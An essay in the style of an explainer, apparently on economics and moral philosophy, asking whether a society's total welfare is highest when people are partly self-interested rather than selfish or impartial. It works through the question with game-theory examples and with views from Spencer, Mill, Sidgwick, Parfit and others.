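# Does a society benefit from partial self-interest?

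## What would it mean for welfare to peak between selfishness and altruism?

Altruism is concern for the welfare of other people. Some economists and philosophers argue that more altruism does not always benefit a society, which can be better off when its members care about others but still favour themselves than when they are wholly selfish or wholly altruistic.

In *The Limits to Altruism*, the Oxford economist Richard Povey (2014) asks whether people are imperfectly altruistic because they live in an imperfect world, or whether the imperfection is somehow useful to society. He separates three things that the everyday word "altruism" conflates: whether an act looks altruistic, whether concern for others motivates it, and whether society gains from it. Every combination is possible. A trader who cares only about profit may serve customers well, and a trade union whose members are loyal to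 one another may gain at the expense of everyone outside it. The definition of altruism therefore can't settle whether more concern for others makes society better off.

### Own welfare and what people aim at

A person's welfare, written v, is how well their own life goes, leaving out any satisfaction they take in the welfare of others. Some economists call it felicity. A person's utility, written u, is a number that describes what they are aiming at. Given two outcomes within reach, people choose the one with the higher utility. Utility and welfare are the same only for a selfish person.

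In *Social preferences*, part of CORE Econ's online economics textbook, a student named Zoë wins £200 and can share it with her flatmate Yvonne. If Zoë cares only about her own money, she keeps all of it. With the altruistic preferences the textbook gives her, she keeps £140 and gives Yvonne £60. Her own welfare is then lower than if she had kept everything, but her utility is as high as possible because she also values Yvonne's £60.

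The usual way to put a number on this is a weighted sum. For each person i,

uᵢ = vᵢ + θ · (the sum of everyone else's v).

The altruism weight θ (theta) is how much a person values a unit of another's own welfare relative to a unit of their own. A selfish person has θ = 0, and an impartial altruist, who counts everyone equally, has θ = 1. Anything in between is partial altruism, or equivalently partial self-interest. When Zoë and Yvonne have £120 each, Zoë would give up at most £4 for Yvonne to have another £10. If a pound does them equal good, Zoë's altruism weight is about 0.4.

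Milchtaich (2012) notes in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* that in 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth called the weight a person gives to another's utility the "coefficient of effective sympathy". Edgeworth supposed that two people bargaining over a contract each try, in a calm moment, to maximise their own utility plus some fraction of the other's, and he expected the fraction to shrink with social distance. Self-interested bargainers could settle on any of a range of contracts. Edgeworth observed that this range narrows as the two coefficients rise, until only the contract with the greatest total utility for the pair remains, so in his account more sympathy always brings people closer to the best result.

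Suppose several societies are alike in everything except the weight θ, which all members of a society share. The disputed claim is that total welfare, plotted against θ, has an interior peak, meaning that it is higher at some weight between 0 and 1 than at either end. This claim compares one society with another, as Milchtaich points out about his own model. Whether a generous person does well or badly among selfish neighbours and how altruism could have evolved are separate questions.

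The weighted sum is a simplification that leaves out people who care about fairness, or who are kind only to those who are kind to them. Milchtaich grants this, but replies that the odd effects he finds appear even when the weight is barely above zero, where many richer descriptions of concern for others reduce to roughly the same sum. The formula also assumes that one can compare a unit of Zoë's welfare with a unit of Yvonne's. Povey (2020) accepts the comparison openly in *Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment*, a later paper that models punishment. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that it makes sense to call equal weighting "impartial" and anything less imperfect only if one accepts such comparisons. Someone who rejects them can't say that total welfare peaks in the middle or anywhere else.

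### Why the total leaves out pleasure in other people's welfare

Total welfare is the sum of everyone's v. Although the theory of altruism is built on u, judging societies by u soon leads to wrong conclusions.

Suppose two people each have own welfare of 10 and cannot affect each other. If both are selfish, their utilities add up to 20. If each gives the other's welfare half the weight of their own, each utility is 15 and the sum is 30. With equal weight, the sum is 40, double the selfish total, although neither person's behavior or own welfare has changed. If each starts at −10 instead, the same shift from selfishness to equal concern lowers the sum from −20 to −40, so altruism would appear to harm people who are already miserable. In a society of n people who each give everyone else's welfare a weight of θ, the sum of utilities is always 1 + (n − 1)θ times the sum of own welfare. For a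 million people with θ at one half, the multiplier is about 500,000.

Within a single society, the multiplier scales every outcome equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. But the question here only compares societies with different weights. If the total counted utilities, altruism would raise or lower it even if nobody acted differently.

One objection to leaving the pleasure out is that people do enjoy their friends' good fortune, and this enjoyment is as real as that of a meal. Povey answers in his survey that if relief from guilt counted as one more good that a person consumes, acts that everyone would want to call altruistic would become a kind of consumption. That shows why an economist who studies altruism needs the distinction, but it hardly shows that the pleasure has no value. Povey makes a better argument in the punishment paper, where he asks which rules the people now alive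 would choose for players who have yet to take their turn. Only the later players have anything at stake. Each chooser weights every later player's own welfare by the same θ, so all the choosers rank the outcomes in the same order, by the sum of own welfare. Anyone with a positive altruism weight, however small, therefore accepts total welfare as the standard for judging other people's affairs, while a wholly selfish person is indifferent between the outcomes.

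Excluding sympathetic feelings from total welfare still has a drawback. The total understates the benefit of altruism where people mostly delight in one another's lives, and overstates it where sympathy mostly means sharing grief. A peak or dip in total welfare reflects people's actions and their consequences.

### Converting the weights that different authors use

Authors scale altruism differently, and the same number can stand for quite different attitudes. The economist Kenneth Corts, who wrote in 2006 about cases in which altruism lowers total welfare, gives a person's own welfare the weight 1 − α and the other person's the weight α. Dividing through by 1 − α turns this into the form above, with

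θ = α / (1 − α).

An α of one quarter therefore corresponds to a θ of one third, and an α of one half means equal concern for oneself and others. When α is 1, the person gives no weight to their own welfare, and there is no corresponding finite θ.

Milchtaich's formula looks nearly identical. It adds 1 − r times a person's own payoff to r times the social payoff. But when the social payoff is the sum of all payoffs, it includes the person's own, which therefore gets a total weight of (1 − r) + r = 1. Everyone else's payoff gets a weight of r, so r is the same as θ. A value of one half therefore means caring about others as much as oneself in Corts's formula, but half as much in Milchtaich's.

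People might instead care about each other's utility rather than each other's own welfare, so that I am glad that you are glad for me. Povey works through the case of two people who each give weight 1 − t to their own welfare and t to the other's utility, with t below 1. Solving the two equations gives u₁ = (v₁ + t·v₂) / (1 + t), so t is again θ. If the two people have different values of t, the conversion is messier. A partner who cares little about me has a utility made up mostly of their own welfare, so my concern for their utility is almost entirely concern for their welfare. Povey avoids this feedback by writing utility directly in terms of everyone's own welfare, which is also the form used here.

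### Impartial altruism and selflessness

"Full altruism" can mean either impartial altruism (θ = 1) or selflessness, which means giving all weight to the welfare of others and none to one's own. Selflessness is the far end of Corts's scale and lies infinitely far along the θ scale. CORE Econ has students draw both cases, one in which Zoë cares as much about Yvonne's consumption as her own and one in which she cares only about Yvonne's. If each extra pound does less good the more pounds a person has, and the two flatmates are otherwise alike, the impartial Zoë splits the £200 evenly and the selfless Zoë gives all of it away. Giving it all away is no better in total than keeping it all, because it only changes which flatmate has nothing.

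For example, two people with the same altruism weight θ can each make two gifts to the other. The first gift leaves the giver 1 worse off and the other person 3 better off. The second leaves the giver 3 worse off and the other person 1 better off. Each person makes the first gift when 3θ is at least 1, so when θ is at least 1/3, and makes the second only when θ is greater than 3. At exactly 1/3 or 3 the giver is indifferent, and we assume that indifferent people do whatever leaves the total higher. Because the two people have the same weight, they always make the same choices.

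| Altruism weight θ | The same on Corts's scale, α | Gifts that each person makes | Own welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | below 1/4 | none | 0 | 0 |
| from 1/3 to 3 | from 1/4 to 3/4 | the gift that costs 1 and brings 3 | 2 | 4 |
| above 3 | above 3/4 | both gifts | 0 | 0 |

People who count their neighbour for more than three times as much as themselves start to hurt themselves badly to do one another small favours. Since the favours go both ways, everyone ends up as badly off as selfish people would be. If one plots total welfare against α, from selfish at 0 to selfless at 1, the graph is a plateau in the middle with equal drops on either side. The centre of the plateau is equal concern for oneself and one's neighbour, so the graph does not show that partial self-interest is better than impartiality. On the selfless side, welfare drops only when people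 go well beyond what an impartial person would do.

The example generalises. Someone with weight θ makes a gift that costs c and brings b whenever θb is at least c. The gift raises total welfare whenever b is greater than c. At θ = 1 the two conditions match. A person with θ = 1/2 refuses to spend 6 to bring someone 10, and a person with θ = 2 spends 15 to bring someone 10. Both choices leave total welfare lower than it could have been. So when people decide on each gift separately and the gifts do not affect one another, equal concern leads to the right decision every time. Even a convincing description of how badly a world of selfless people would go therefore gives no reason to prefer self-interest to equal concern. Povey sets aside people with θ above 1, whom he calls "martyrs", and looks for problems between 0 and 1, where an interior peak would have to be.

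### What impartial people can always achieve

In the gift example, nobody needs to think about what the other person will do. Milchtaich observes that altruism has the expected effect of raising the social payoff or leaving it unchanged, without further conditions, only when each person's best choice is independent of everyone else's, as it is here. In most social situations, people's best choices depend on what others do. To predict what people will do, economists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that nobody would want to change alone, given what the others do and what each person cares about.

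In an example from CORE Econ, two farmers, Anil and Bala, can each use a toxic pesticide or a gentler method of pest control. If both use the gentler method, each earns 3. If both use the pesticide, each earns 2. If only one uses it, that one earns 4 and the other earns 1. We can treat these earnings as each farmer's own welfare. When both are selfish, each does better with the pesticide whatever the other does, so in equilibrium both use it and their total welfare is 4. Both would be better off if they both used the gentler method, which would give a total of 6, but neither can bring that about by changing alone.

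Now suppose Anil has an altruism weight of θ. If Bala uses the gentler method, Anil compares 3 + 3θ for using it too with 4 + θ for using the pesticide. If Bala uses the pesticide, Anil compares 1 + 4θ for the gentler method with 2 + 2θ for the pesticide. In both cases, the two options are equal at θ = 1/2. Below 1/2, both farmers stay with the pesticide and the total is 4. Above 1/2, both switch and the total is 6, so they can get the full benefit without caring about each other as much as themselves.

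A short proof shows that equal concern never has to do worse than this, or leave people worse off than if they cared less. The philosopher and lawyer Donald Regan reached this point in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) through act-utilitarianism, the doctrine that an act is right if no other act open to the person would have better consequences. Regan complained that writers on the doctrine rarely separated the question of whether everyone's following it guarantees the best result for the group from the question of whether everyone's following it is always compatible with that result. He concluded that it is always compatible with the best result but doesn't guarantee it. Corts later restated the compatibility claim in terms of equilibrium, which lets it be proved in a few lines.

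Suppose that everyone has θ = 1. Each person's utility is then their own welfare plus everyone else's, which is total welfare. If their combined choices produce the highest possible total, no one can gain by changing only their own choice, because no other combination produces a higher total. The best outcome is therefore an equilibrium.

It may not be the only one, since several people changing together may be able to improve a state of affairs that no single person can. This is why Regan's other answer is no. For the same reason, Hayward argues more recently in *Doing Our “Best”?* that altruists who each do their individual best can do worse than people who reason as a team.

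The proof shows that impartial people always have the best attainable outcome available to them as an equilibrium. If they reach it, and if people with a lower weight have no options that impartial people lack, then no lower weight can produce higher welfare than equal concern. Anyone who believes in an interior peak below θ = 1 therefore has to explain why one of these conditions fails. Impartial people might settle into a worse equilibrium, or they might not know which of their choices would raise the total. Changing θ might also change what is possible, if some good things in life are available only to people who favour themselves or a few others.

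Another gap is that the proof covers only fully equal concern (θ = 1). At θ = 0.9 people's aims still differ a little, and the proof doesn't rule out total welfare being lower there than at θ = 0.5. Welfare could rise with θ, fall as θ nears 1, and then jump back to its maximum at θ = 1. In that case, if real people can come close to impartiality but never reach it, they would have good reason to stop at the earlier peak, and the believers in partial self-interest would be right in practice.

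### The shapes the curve could take

In the farmers example, welfare rises in a single step at one half. In the two-gifts example, it rises in a step at one third, then stays flat up to equal concern and beyond. Along this flat stretch, some self-interest does no harm, contrary to what moralists tend to say, but it does no good either. For example, a society at θ = 0.4 would have the same welfare if it became more altruistic.

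For the claim to hold, welfare must rise with altruism and then begin to fall before people care about others as much as themselves. Povey derives this pattern in his model of punishment and describes a "Goldilocks" level of altruism, neither too high nor too low.

Welfare can also dip between selfishness and altruism, which makes partial altruism worse than either extreme. The economist Oded Stark, in a passage that Povey quotes, warned that a little altruism might leave people worse off than none, even though a great deal of it would almost always help. Stark found this troubling because he thought altruism has to grow gradually. A group that tried to become more caring would first become worse off, and he suggested that this might be one reason why so many societies consist of self-interested people. If he is right, the fact that people are partly or mostly selfish is weak evidence that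 selfishness serves them well, because they might be better off with much more altruism but unable to get there without first losing welfare.

Milchtaich examines when total welfare falls as altruism rises in symmetric games, where all players face the same choices and payoffs. A small increase in everyone's altruism can lower what they all receive, but only at an unstable equilibrium. Roughly, an equilibrium is unstable if, once everyone drifts a little away from it, each person has reason to drift further. At stable equilibria, the same increase raises payoffs or leaves them unchanged. In his example of two competing firms, the market has one equilibrium of each kind. As the firms' concern for each other grows, their profits rise at the stable equilibrium and fall at the unstable one. The effect of altruism can therefore depend on which equilibrium a society is in. The result does not carry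 over to every case in which people's positions differ, such as those of a parent and child or an employer and worker, so in some of those cases welfare could fall as altruism rises even at a stable equilibrium.

Economists and philosophers have proposed several obstacles, any of which might make welfare start to fall before people reach equal concern for themselves and others. People might lose their personal attachments, have less incentive to work, or not know what others want. Those who can count on help might become careless, people might fail to coordinate, and kind people might be reluctant to enforce rules.

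## Would people be better off if nobody put themselves first?

### Living for others

The French philosopher Auguste Comte, who coined the word "altruism", thought that people should try to stop loving themselves altogether. His rule was *vivre pour autrui*, to live for others. He thought even loving one's neighbour as oneself was too lax, because it left room for personal calculation. Comte believed that every inclination has its own organ in the brain, which grows with exercise and wastes away without it, so people could weaken their self-regarding desires by refusing to satisfy them. He condemned any indulgence, even in food, beyond what health and strength required.

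John Stuart Mill agreed with Comte that the good of humanity is the ultimate test of right and wrong, but in his 1865 essays on Comte he objected that Comte had also made it the only permissible motive. Someone can judge rules by whether they serve everybody and still want things for themselves most of the time. Mill asked whether people might not "obtain a greater sum of happiness when each pursues his own", within rules that the good of others requires, than when each makes the good of others their only aim. He thought life has too few enjoyments for people to give up all the personal ones, and that having enough of these usually makes people kinder. He also saw a contradiction in Comte's ideal. If everyone feels their self-denial as a real sacrifice, it can't produce happiness for all, because the people it is supposed to make happy are the ones making the sacrifice.

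Mill compared selflessness with self-interest under rules, but he did not compare either of them with equal concern. He thought society should insist only that people do no harm and do the good they have undertaken to do. Beyond that, he wanted education to encourage devotion to others, and wrote that "there cannot be too much of it" so long as nobody is forced into it. He objected to treating every personal pleasure as a vice, which gives little support to the view that total welfare is highest when people give others less than equal concern.

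### When everyone gives and nobody keeps

In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Herbert Spencer argued that pure egoism and pure altruism are both self-defeating, and that people need a compromise between them.

Spencer's case for egoism starts from the fact that a creature has to live before it can act. He describes a mother who goes on breastfeeding beyond her strength and becomes too ill to look after her other children. A father works punishing hours for his family, collapses, and spends the extra earnings on his recovery. Even parents who cared only about their families would have stopped sooner if they had foreseen these results, so the examples support foresight more than self-interest. Spencer also relied on the idea that children inherit the vigour or weakness their parents acquire during life, which biologists have since abandoned.

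He argues that selfish people do badly too. Customers who don't pay their bills push up prices for those who do, and citizens who ignore public affairs leave government to adventurers and then suffer under their rule.

In his best-known argument, Spencer imagines a world in which everyone lives for others and gets pleasure only from seeing them pleased. Each person's pleasure then depends on someone else's, so Spencer asks, "Where, then, is the pleasure to begin?" He compares such people to a cluster of bodies that warm one another. If each stops producing heat and relies on what the others radiate, the whole cluster goes cold. Similarly, somebody has to enjoy something for themselves before anyone else can enjoy it in sympathy.

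Povey's algebra for two people who care about each other's utility partly supports Spencer. When t, the weight on the other's utility, reaches 1, the two equations become u₁ = u₂ and u₂ = u₁. Any number satisfies them, and neither person's own welfare appears in them. This happens only when t is exactly 1. At t = 0.99, each person's utility is still nearly an even average of the two people's own welfare.

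*Altruism*, a handbook chapter by Seglow, gives a modern version of the argument: "a world of perfect altruists is a logical impossibility" because everyone would attend to other people's preferences and have none of their own. I think this goes too far. Selfless people still get cold, hungry and ill, so they have plenty to care about if each cares about how well the others' lives go, leaving sympathy aside. A world of selfless people is possible, but it would work badly. In the example of the two gifts, such people wore each other out with favours whose burdens outweighed their benefits.

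Seglow also imagines two altruists who each insist that the other take the last seat on a bus. If each values only the other's comfort, neither has a reason to sit, and the seat may stay empty. But an impartial passenger who sees that the other won't sit takes the seat, because one person sitting is better than none.

Several of Spencer's other arguments work better against selflessness than against equal concern. He points out that universal self-sacrifice needs people who give without thinking of themselves and then accept their neighbours' sacrifices without thinking of others. An impartial person avoids this difficulty by accepting a gift when it helps them more than giving it up hurts the giver. Spencer also argues that if everyone gives away what they have worked for and receives the same amount from someone else, people gain nothing on average and waste time on the exchange. The total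 benefit could rise only if people preferred what they received to what they had made, and Spencer calls it absurd that anyone would work for the thing they enjoy less. But bakers do this every day when they bake more bread than they could eat. Gifts can also raise the total benefit when some people need a thing much more than others do.

Spencer meant to refute impartiality as well as selflessness. He treated the two as almost the same, reasoning that one person's happiness is a tiny part of everyone's. That is true of the total but misleading about individual choices. If I can either rest or run an errand for a stranger, everyone else's welfare is the same either way, so being impartial means weighing only my welfare against the stranger's, and mine counts equally.

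Spencer has a better point about pleasures that can't be given to someone else. A boy who wins at marbles, an inventor who gets a machine to work and a poet who finds the right words each feel a pleasure that no one else could have felt in their place. A society in which nobody pursued such things would be worse off. Spencer regarded his compromise as temporary, though. He expected human nature to adapt to social life until people helped one another spontaneously and with pleasure, and few were badly enough off to need anyone's sacrifice.

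### A middle path that turns out to be impartial

Dubey and Tauman (2017), in *Selfishness vs Altruism vs Balance*, also set a middle path against two extremes, and prove a small theorem about it. Chance picks a game for two players, who both know which game it is. A selfish player values only their own money. A selfless player, whom Dubey and Tauman call altruistic, values only the other's. A balanced player values the average of the two. More generally, players put a weight c on their own money and 1 − c on the other player's, so that in terms of the altruism weight

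θ = (1 − c) / c.

Balance means that c is one half, which makes θ equal to 1. Balance is therefore impartial altruism, so a result in favor of balance doesn't support partial self-interest.

The theorem assumes that each player is as likely to land in one role as in the other. Suppose that the best combined result in some game is 12, with 10 going to the player in the lucky role and 2 to the other. By the selfish standard, a player gets 10 half the time and 2 half the time, which averages 6. By the selfless standard, the player values the other's 2 and the other's 10 equally often, and the average is again 6. By the balanced standard it is 6 every time. Any other weight gives the same answer, because the player's valuations of the two roles,

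10c + 2(1 − c) and 2c + 10(1 − c),

always add up to 12.

When roles are shared evenly, every standard ranks ways of playing by the combined money they bring, so nothing can beat reaching the highest combined result in every game. Balanced players, like all impartial people, have an equilibrium that does this. They do strictly better than selfish players if selfish players could not sustain the best combined result in at least one game, and the same condition applies to the comparison with selfless players. The same reasoning applies to every weight in between, so under these conditions no partly selfish pair can do better than an impartial pair at its best.

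The qualifier "at its best" is needed because balanced players may have other equilibria that pay them much less, as Dubey and Tauman acknowledge in a footnote. Their version of the prisoner's dilemma has such an equilibrium. In that game, if both players cooperate, each loses 3 dollars, and if both defect, each loses 5. If only one defects, the defector loses 1 and the cooperator loses 12.

A selfish player defects whatever the other does, because this means losing 1 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 5 instead of 12 against a defector. A selfless player always cooperates, because this saves a cooperating partner 9 and a defecting partner 4. A balanced player tries to minimize the combined loss, which is 6 if both cooperate, 13 if only one does and 10 if neither does. So a balanced player cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector. Two balanced players may settle into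 losing either 3 each or 5 each, and if they are losing 5 each, neither can reduce the combined loss by switching alone.

These payoffs imply that cooperation becomes the best answer to cooperation once the altruism weight θ reaches 2/9, but becomes the best answer to defection only once θ reaches 7/4. Between those values, both the good and the bad equilibrium exist, so a pair with a θ of one half can end up in either, just as an impartial pair can. People are certain to avoid the bad equilibrium only if they give the other player's payoff nearly twice the weight of their own. Selflessness therefore guarantees the good result here, although it did so much harm in the exchange of gifts.

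Dubey and Tauman then let each player choose a selfish, selfless or balanced computer program to play the dilemma for them. The table shows how much money a player ends up with.

| The player's program | Against a selfish program | Against a selfless program | Against a balanced program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −5 | −1 | −5 |
| Selfless | −12 | −3 | −3 |
| Balanced | −5 | −3 | −3 |

The balanced program does at least as well as the selfless one against every opponent, and far better against a selfish opponent, so nobody has reason to choose the selfless program. Once that program is ruled out, the balanced program does as well as the selfish one against a selfish opponent and better against a balanced opponent. Two balanced programs and two selfish programs are both equilibria, but Dubey and Tauman conclude from these comparisons that the balanced pair is more stable.

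This depends heavily on the −3 in the bottom right corner, where two balanced programs meet and cooperate. If they kept defecting against each other instead, that number would be −5. The selfish program would then do at least as well as the balanced one against every opponent, and better against a selfless one. With the balanced program eliminated, the selfish program would also beat the selfless one outright, so it would win by the same reasoning that previously favored balance.

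### What equal concern might cost

Dubey and Tauman also assume that players of every type earn the same money from the same choices. Several philosophers would disagree, because they suspect that people who cared equally about everyone would lose some of the things that make their own lives go well.

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick (1907) held that each person's happiness counts equally. Yet he denied that people should care about others' happiness as much as their own, because this "would not under actual circumstances promote the universal happiness". He argued that people know their own needs better than other people's and have more opportunities to meet them. He also argued that people work hardest when they have something to gain, so they would produce less without that incentive.

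The arguments from knowledge and opportunity don't require anyone to be less than impartial. If an hour of my time would do 5 units of good for me but only 3 for a stranger, because I know so little about what the stranger wants, I should spend it on myself even with an altruism weight of 1. To an observer, I would look like someone who puts himself first. The argument from effort is different because what people care about affects how much there is to share. If Sidgwick is right about effort, equal concern would leave less to share.

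Sidgwick defends special affection for family and friends in the same way. The pleasures that people value most come from affection. People also study the needs of those they love, so their help is less likely to go wrong. Recipients tend to respond with gratitude and affection, so he thought such help less likely than ordinary charity to weaken their own efforts. Most people can feel strongly about only a few others. If they suppressed these attachments, they would feel "but a watery kindness" (a phrase he takes from Aristotle) towards everyone, and it would be too weak to restrain their self-love. Loosening family ties to make people impartial could therefore make them more selfish.

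Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks what would happen if the attempt succeeded. He calls people "pure do-gooders" if they are always disposed to do whatever would make the outcome best. If the best outcome is the one with the highest total welfare, pure do-gooders have an altruism weight of exactly 1. His argument against a world full of them runs roughly as follows:

- Most of people's happiness comes from acting on certain strong desires, such as those involved in loving particular people and the desire to work well.
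- Pure do-gooders would spend most of their time trying to improve the world as a whole, so they would seldom act on these desires.
- A world of pure do-gooders would therefore probably contain much less happiness than a world of people with some other set of motives.

This could be so even if every pure do-gooder always chose the best act available. The disposition itself would do the damage, by taking away a kind of happiness that no single well-chosen act can restore. Equal concern could therefore fall short despite the earlier proof, because people who love some people more than others may have better outcomes open to them. Parfit adds that people deceive themselves. Someone who wants a rival dead will easily come to believe that the death would be for the best, so it is safer if people have a strong aversion to killing that doesn't depend on calculating the consequences.

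Parfit says he is assuming the factual claim, not proving it, though he thinks it is probably true. He adds that a world of pure do-gooders might be worse than one in which people had the best motives possible for them, yet no worse than the actual world.

I am unsure how strong the second step is. Pure do-gooders would have little time for friends today because so many strangers are in desperate need. If everyone had been a pure do-gooder for a generation, much of that need would be gone, as Spencer expected for other reasons, leaving more time for friendship. Parfit says that morality would ask much less of each person if everyone had the right motives. He also thinks that a few pure do-gooders would probably improve the world as it is, although a world of them would go badly. But even with more time for friends, a pure do-gooder's love would always be conditional on there being no greater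 good to do.

In *Moral Saints*, Susan Wolf (1982) raises a similar worry about a single life. A moral saint is a person whose every action is as morally good as possible, and Wolf is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are like that. The first criticism in Sider's teaching handout, *Wolf on Moral Saints*, is that moral virtues this extreme tend to crowd out the non-moral ones. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, Wolf describes two kinds of saint. The Loving Saint is happy when others are happy. The Rational Saint still has personal desires but, out of duty, doesn't act on them.

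By the measure of total welfare used here, the Rational Saint plainly loses something. The Loving Saint is harder to place, because own welfare leaves out happiness that comes from the happiness of others, so a Loving Saint could feel content every day and still score very low. Wolf asks whether anyone should want to live like this, but the answer doesn't settle whether society would gain, since a saint who leads a narrow life and saves ten others has raised the total by a great deal.

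Robert Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replied that the people who first come to mind as saints were intensely interesting. This is weak evidence about saints in general, since dull ones are easily forgotten. But Adams also says there are considerable joys "that only saints can know". If so, people who become impartial gain some good things as well as losing others. Parfit mentions one such gain, the happiness of believing that one is doing good. Nobody in this debate has tried to measure whether the gains outweigh the losses.

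### Could an impartial person keep their attachments?

Defenders of impartiality can reply that someone who cared equally about everyone, and understood how people work, would keep their friendships and family ties because these do so much good. Sidgwick likewise argues that we can judge conduct by the general happiness without always consciously aiming at it. If people make the world happier by acting from other motives, then by that same standard they should have those motives.

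We often don't need a special theory of motives to reply. A stranger asks for help from a father who has promised to take his daughter swimming. If the father is impartial, he counts his daughter's disappointment, her trust in his future promises and his own pleasure in the afternoon. Even with an altruism weight of exactly 1, he will go swimming unless the stranger's need is fairly serious.

The hard cases are those in which a stranger would still gain more even after all the effects are counted. In Parfit's example, Clare can give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one. She helps her child because she loves him or her. Suppose that their bond is worth 20 to the two of them, that the child's benefit is worth 2, and that the stranger's would have been worth 8. The total is then 22. If Clare were the sort of person who would have helped the stranger, she would not have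 this bond with her child, and the total would be 8. An impartial observer who could choose Clare's character would therefore choose for her to love her child as she does.

The observer would like it even better if Clare loved her child and helped the stranger too, for a total of 28. If people could manage this, there would be no case for partiality. Parfit thinks they can't, because nobody stops loving their child whenever someone else's need is greater. He says that Clare acts wrongly when she favours her child, since she could have done more good, but that she isn't to blame, because it would have been wrong to rid herself of the love that moved her. He accepts that if Clare had to choose between her child's life and the lives of several strangers, it might have been better overall if she had never loved the child.

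I have been using the altruism weight to describe what people act on when they choose. If the weight means that, accepting the reply means conceding the case for partiality. If love really does require people to favour those they love in cases like Clare's, and if it does more good than harm, then a society whose members always act on equal concern is not the best one possible. But this is no objection to equal concern as a standard for choosing between societies or characters. By that standard, Clare should keep her love, but she should give it up if it came to do more harm than good.

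The concession is also awkward for believers in partial self-interest, because Clare favours her child rather than herself. She might count her child twice as much as herself and a stranger a fifth as much, in which case no single altruism weight describes her. A parent who kept nothing back for themselves would fit most of what Sidgwick and Parfit say about affection. Their arguments about people's own pursuits come closer to supporting self-interest. Parfit mentions the desire to work well, and Sidgwick thought that people need to pursue interests such as truth and beauty for their own sake. Someone absorbed in such a pursuit will spend time and money on it that could have done more good elsewhere, and this is hard to distinguish in practice from favouring oneself.

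These arguments also don't imply that people should be about as self-interested as they are now. Parfit guesses that if all rich people gave the poor the amount that would be best for them all to give, people as well off as he was might each have to give away a quarter or half of their income.

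## Do people need a personal stake in order to work?

Sidgwick thought people produce less when they have nothing to gain by producing more. Economists call anything that ties a person's gain to their conduct an incentive, and few doubt that incentives make people work harder. People draw two conclusions from this, and only one favours partial self-interest.

One conclusion is that incentives make up for people's limited concern for others. Most people care more about themselves than about strangers, so a town that wants bread has to pay its bakers, who would bake without pay if they cared enough about their customers. The other is that self-interest is useful in itself because it makes people respond to incentives. Wages and bonuses motivate people who want things for themselves, but they wouldn't motivate people who wanted nothing for themselves.

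Pay can motivate partly selfish people to work, but that doesn't show that their selfishness benefits society. If pay only makes up for their selfishness, impartial people, who care equally about everyone, would do at least as well without it. Self-interest is useful in itself only if partly selfish people working for pay would do better than impartial people working under whatever arrangement suits them best.

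### Ten people who share everything

Suppose that n people each choose how hard to work. Someone who puts in effort e produces e units of output and bears a burden of e²/2, so each extra bit of effort is more tiring than the last. The group pools its output and splits it equally. Person i's own welfare is then

vᵢ = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n − eᵢ²/2.

When someone produces one more unit, they receive 1/n of it and the other n − 1 people receive 1/n each. With an altruism weight of θ, they value the unit at 1/n + θ(n − 1)/n. They keep working until the burden of the next unit, which equals e, has risen to that value, so

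e = (1 + θ(n − 1)) / n.

The unit is worth 1 to the group, so the best level of effort is 1. Each person's welfare is e − e²/2. The results for ten people are as follows.

| Altruism weight θ | Effort of each | Own welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.172 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.399 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.496 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.095 |

Selfish people ignore nine-tenths of the value of their work, so they do only a tenth as much as they would if they cared about others as much as themselves. Welfare keeps rising as concern for others grows, up to equal concern, but most of the gain comes early. When people give others half the weight they give themselves, they close three-quarters of the welfare gap between selfishness and equal concern. People who give each other person twice the weight they give themselves work so hard that they end up exactly as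 badly off as selfish people.

If everyone instead keeps what they produce, each person's own welfare is e − e²/2, which is highest when e is 1. Their work no longer affects anyone else, so it makes no difference how much they care about others. Everyone reaches 0.5, including people who are entirely selfish. Impartial people also reach 0.5 under the earlier arrangement, but selfish people do not. Private reward therefore replaces altruism in this example without improving on it.

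As n grows, selfish effort falls towards zero, while the effort of people with a weight of θ falls only to about θ. But the formula assumes that they care about every member of the group. Someone in a pool of a million who loves four relatives as much as themselves and cares about nobody else will choose an effort of five millionths. The family affection that Sidgwick and Parfit valued therefore adds almost no effort to work whose benefits go mainly to strangers.

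Impartial people respond less to pay, but this need not be a drawback, because the good their work does motivates them. If an employer offers an impartial worker another £10 and the two are equally well off, the worker sees only a transfer of money between them and no reason to work harder. Selfish people need the £10 because the good the work does is not enough to motivate them. An impartial worker who doesn't know how much good the work does might still learn it from the wage, but using prices as information in this way doesn't require anyone to want the money.

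Self-interest would have an advantage if it made work less tiring. If people working for themselves bore a burden of only e²/4, they would choose an effort of 2 and reach a welfare of 1, twice what the impartial group achieves. Sidgwick may have had something like this in mind. But the usual case for incentives doesn't depend on this, because it concerns who gets the output, not how tiring the work is.

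### Paying partly by work and partly by need

People on a shared farm can't simply keep what they produce, because nobody's output is separate from anyone else's. In *Labour Allocation in a Cooperative Enterprise* (1966), the economist Amartya Sen modelled a cooperative that distributes part of its income by need and the rest by work. Moene's *Lecture notes on economic institutions compared* uses a compact model of the same kind in which all members are alike, so paying by need means paying everyone equally. It measures sympathy among the members by S = (1 + θ(n − 1))/n, the same expression as in the equal-sharing pool. S ranges from 1/n for selfish members to 1 for impartial ones.

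Members work too little if the cooperative pays only by need, for the same reason as before, and too much if it pays only by work. The farm has a fixed amount of land, so an extra hour of labour adds less to the harvest than the average hour. But the member who works that extra hour earns a share of income based on the average, and the difference comes out of the other members' pay.

For example, suppose that ten members farm land on which output rises with the square root of total labour, that they buy no other inputs, and that the burden of effort is again e²/2. We can choose the units so that the best level of effort is 1, which gives each member a welfare of 1.5. Moene's equations then lead to these levels of own welfare:

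| Altruism weight θ | Pay by need only | Pay by work only | Half by need, half by work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.44 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The best mix of pay by work and pay by need is the same however much the members sympathize with one another. The share that the cooperative pays by work should equal what an extra hour adds to output divided by what the average hour earns after the cost of other inputs. In this example, that share is one half. With full sympathy, every other mix does equally well.

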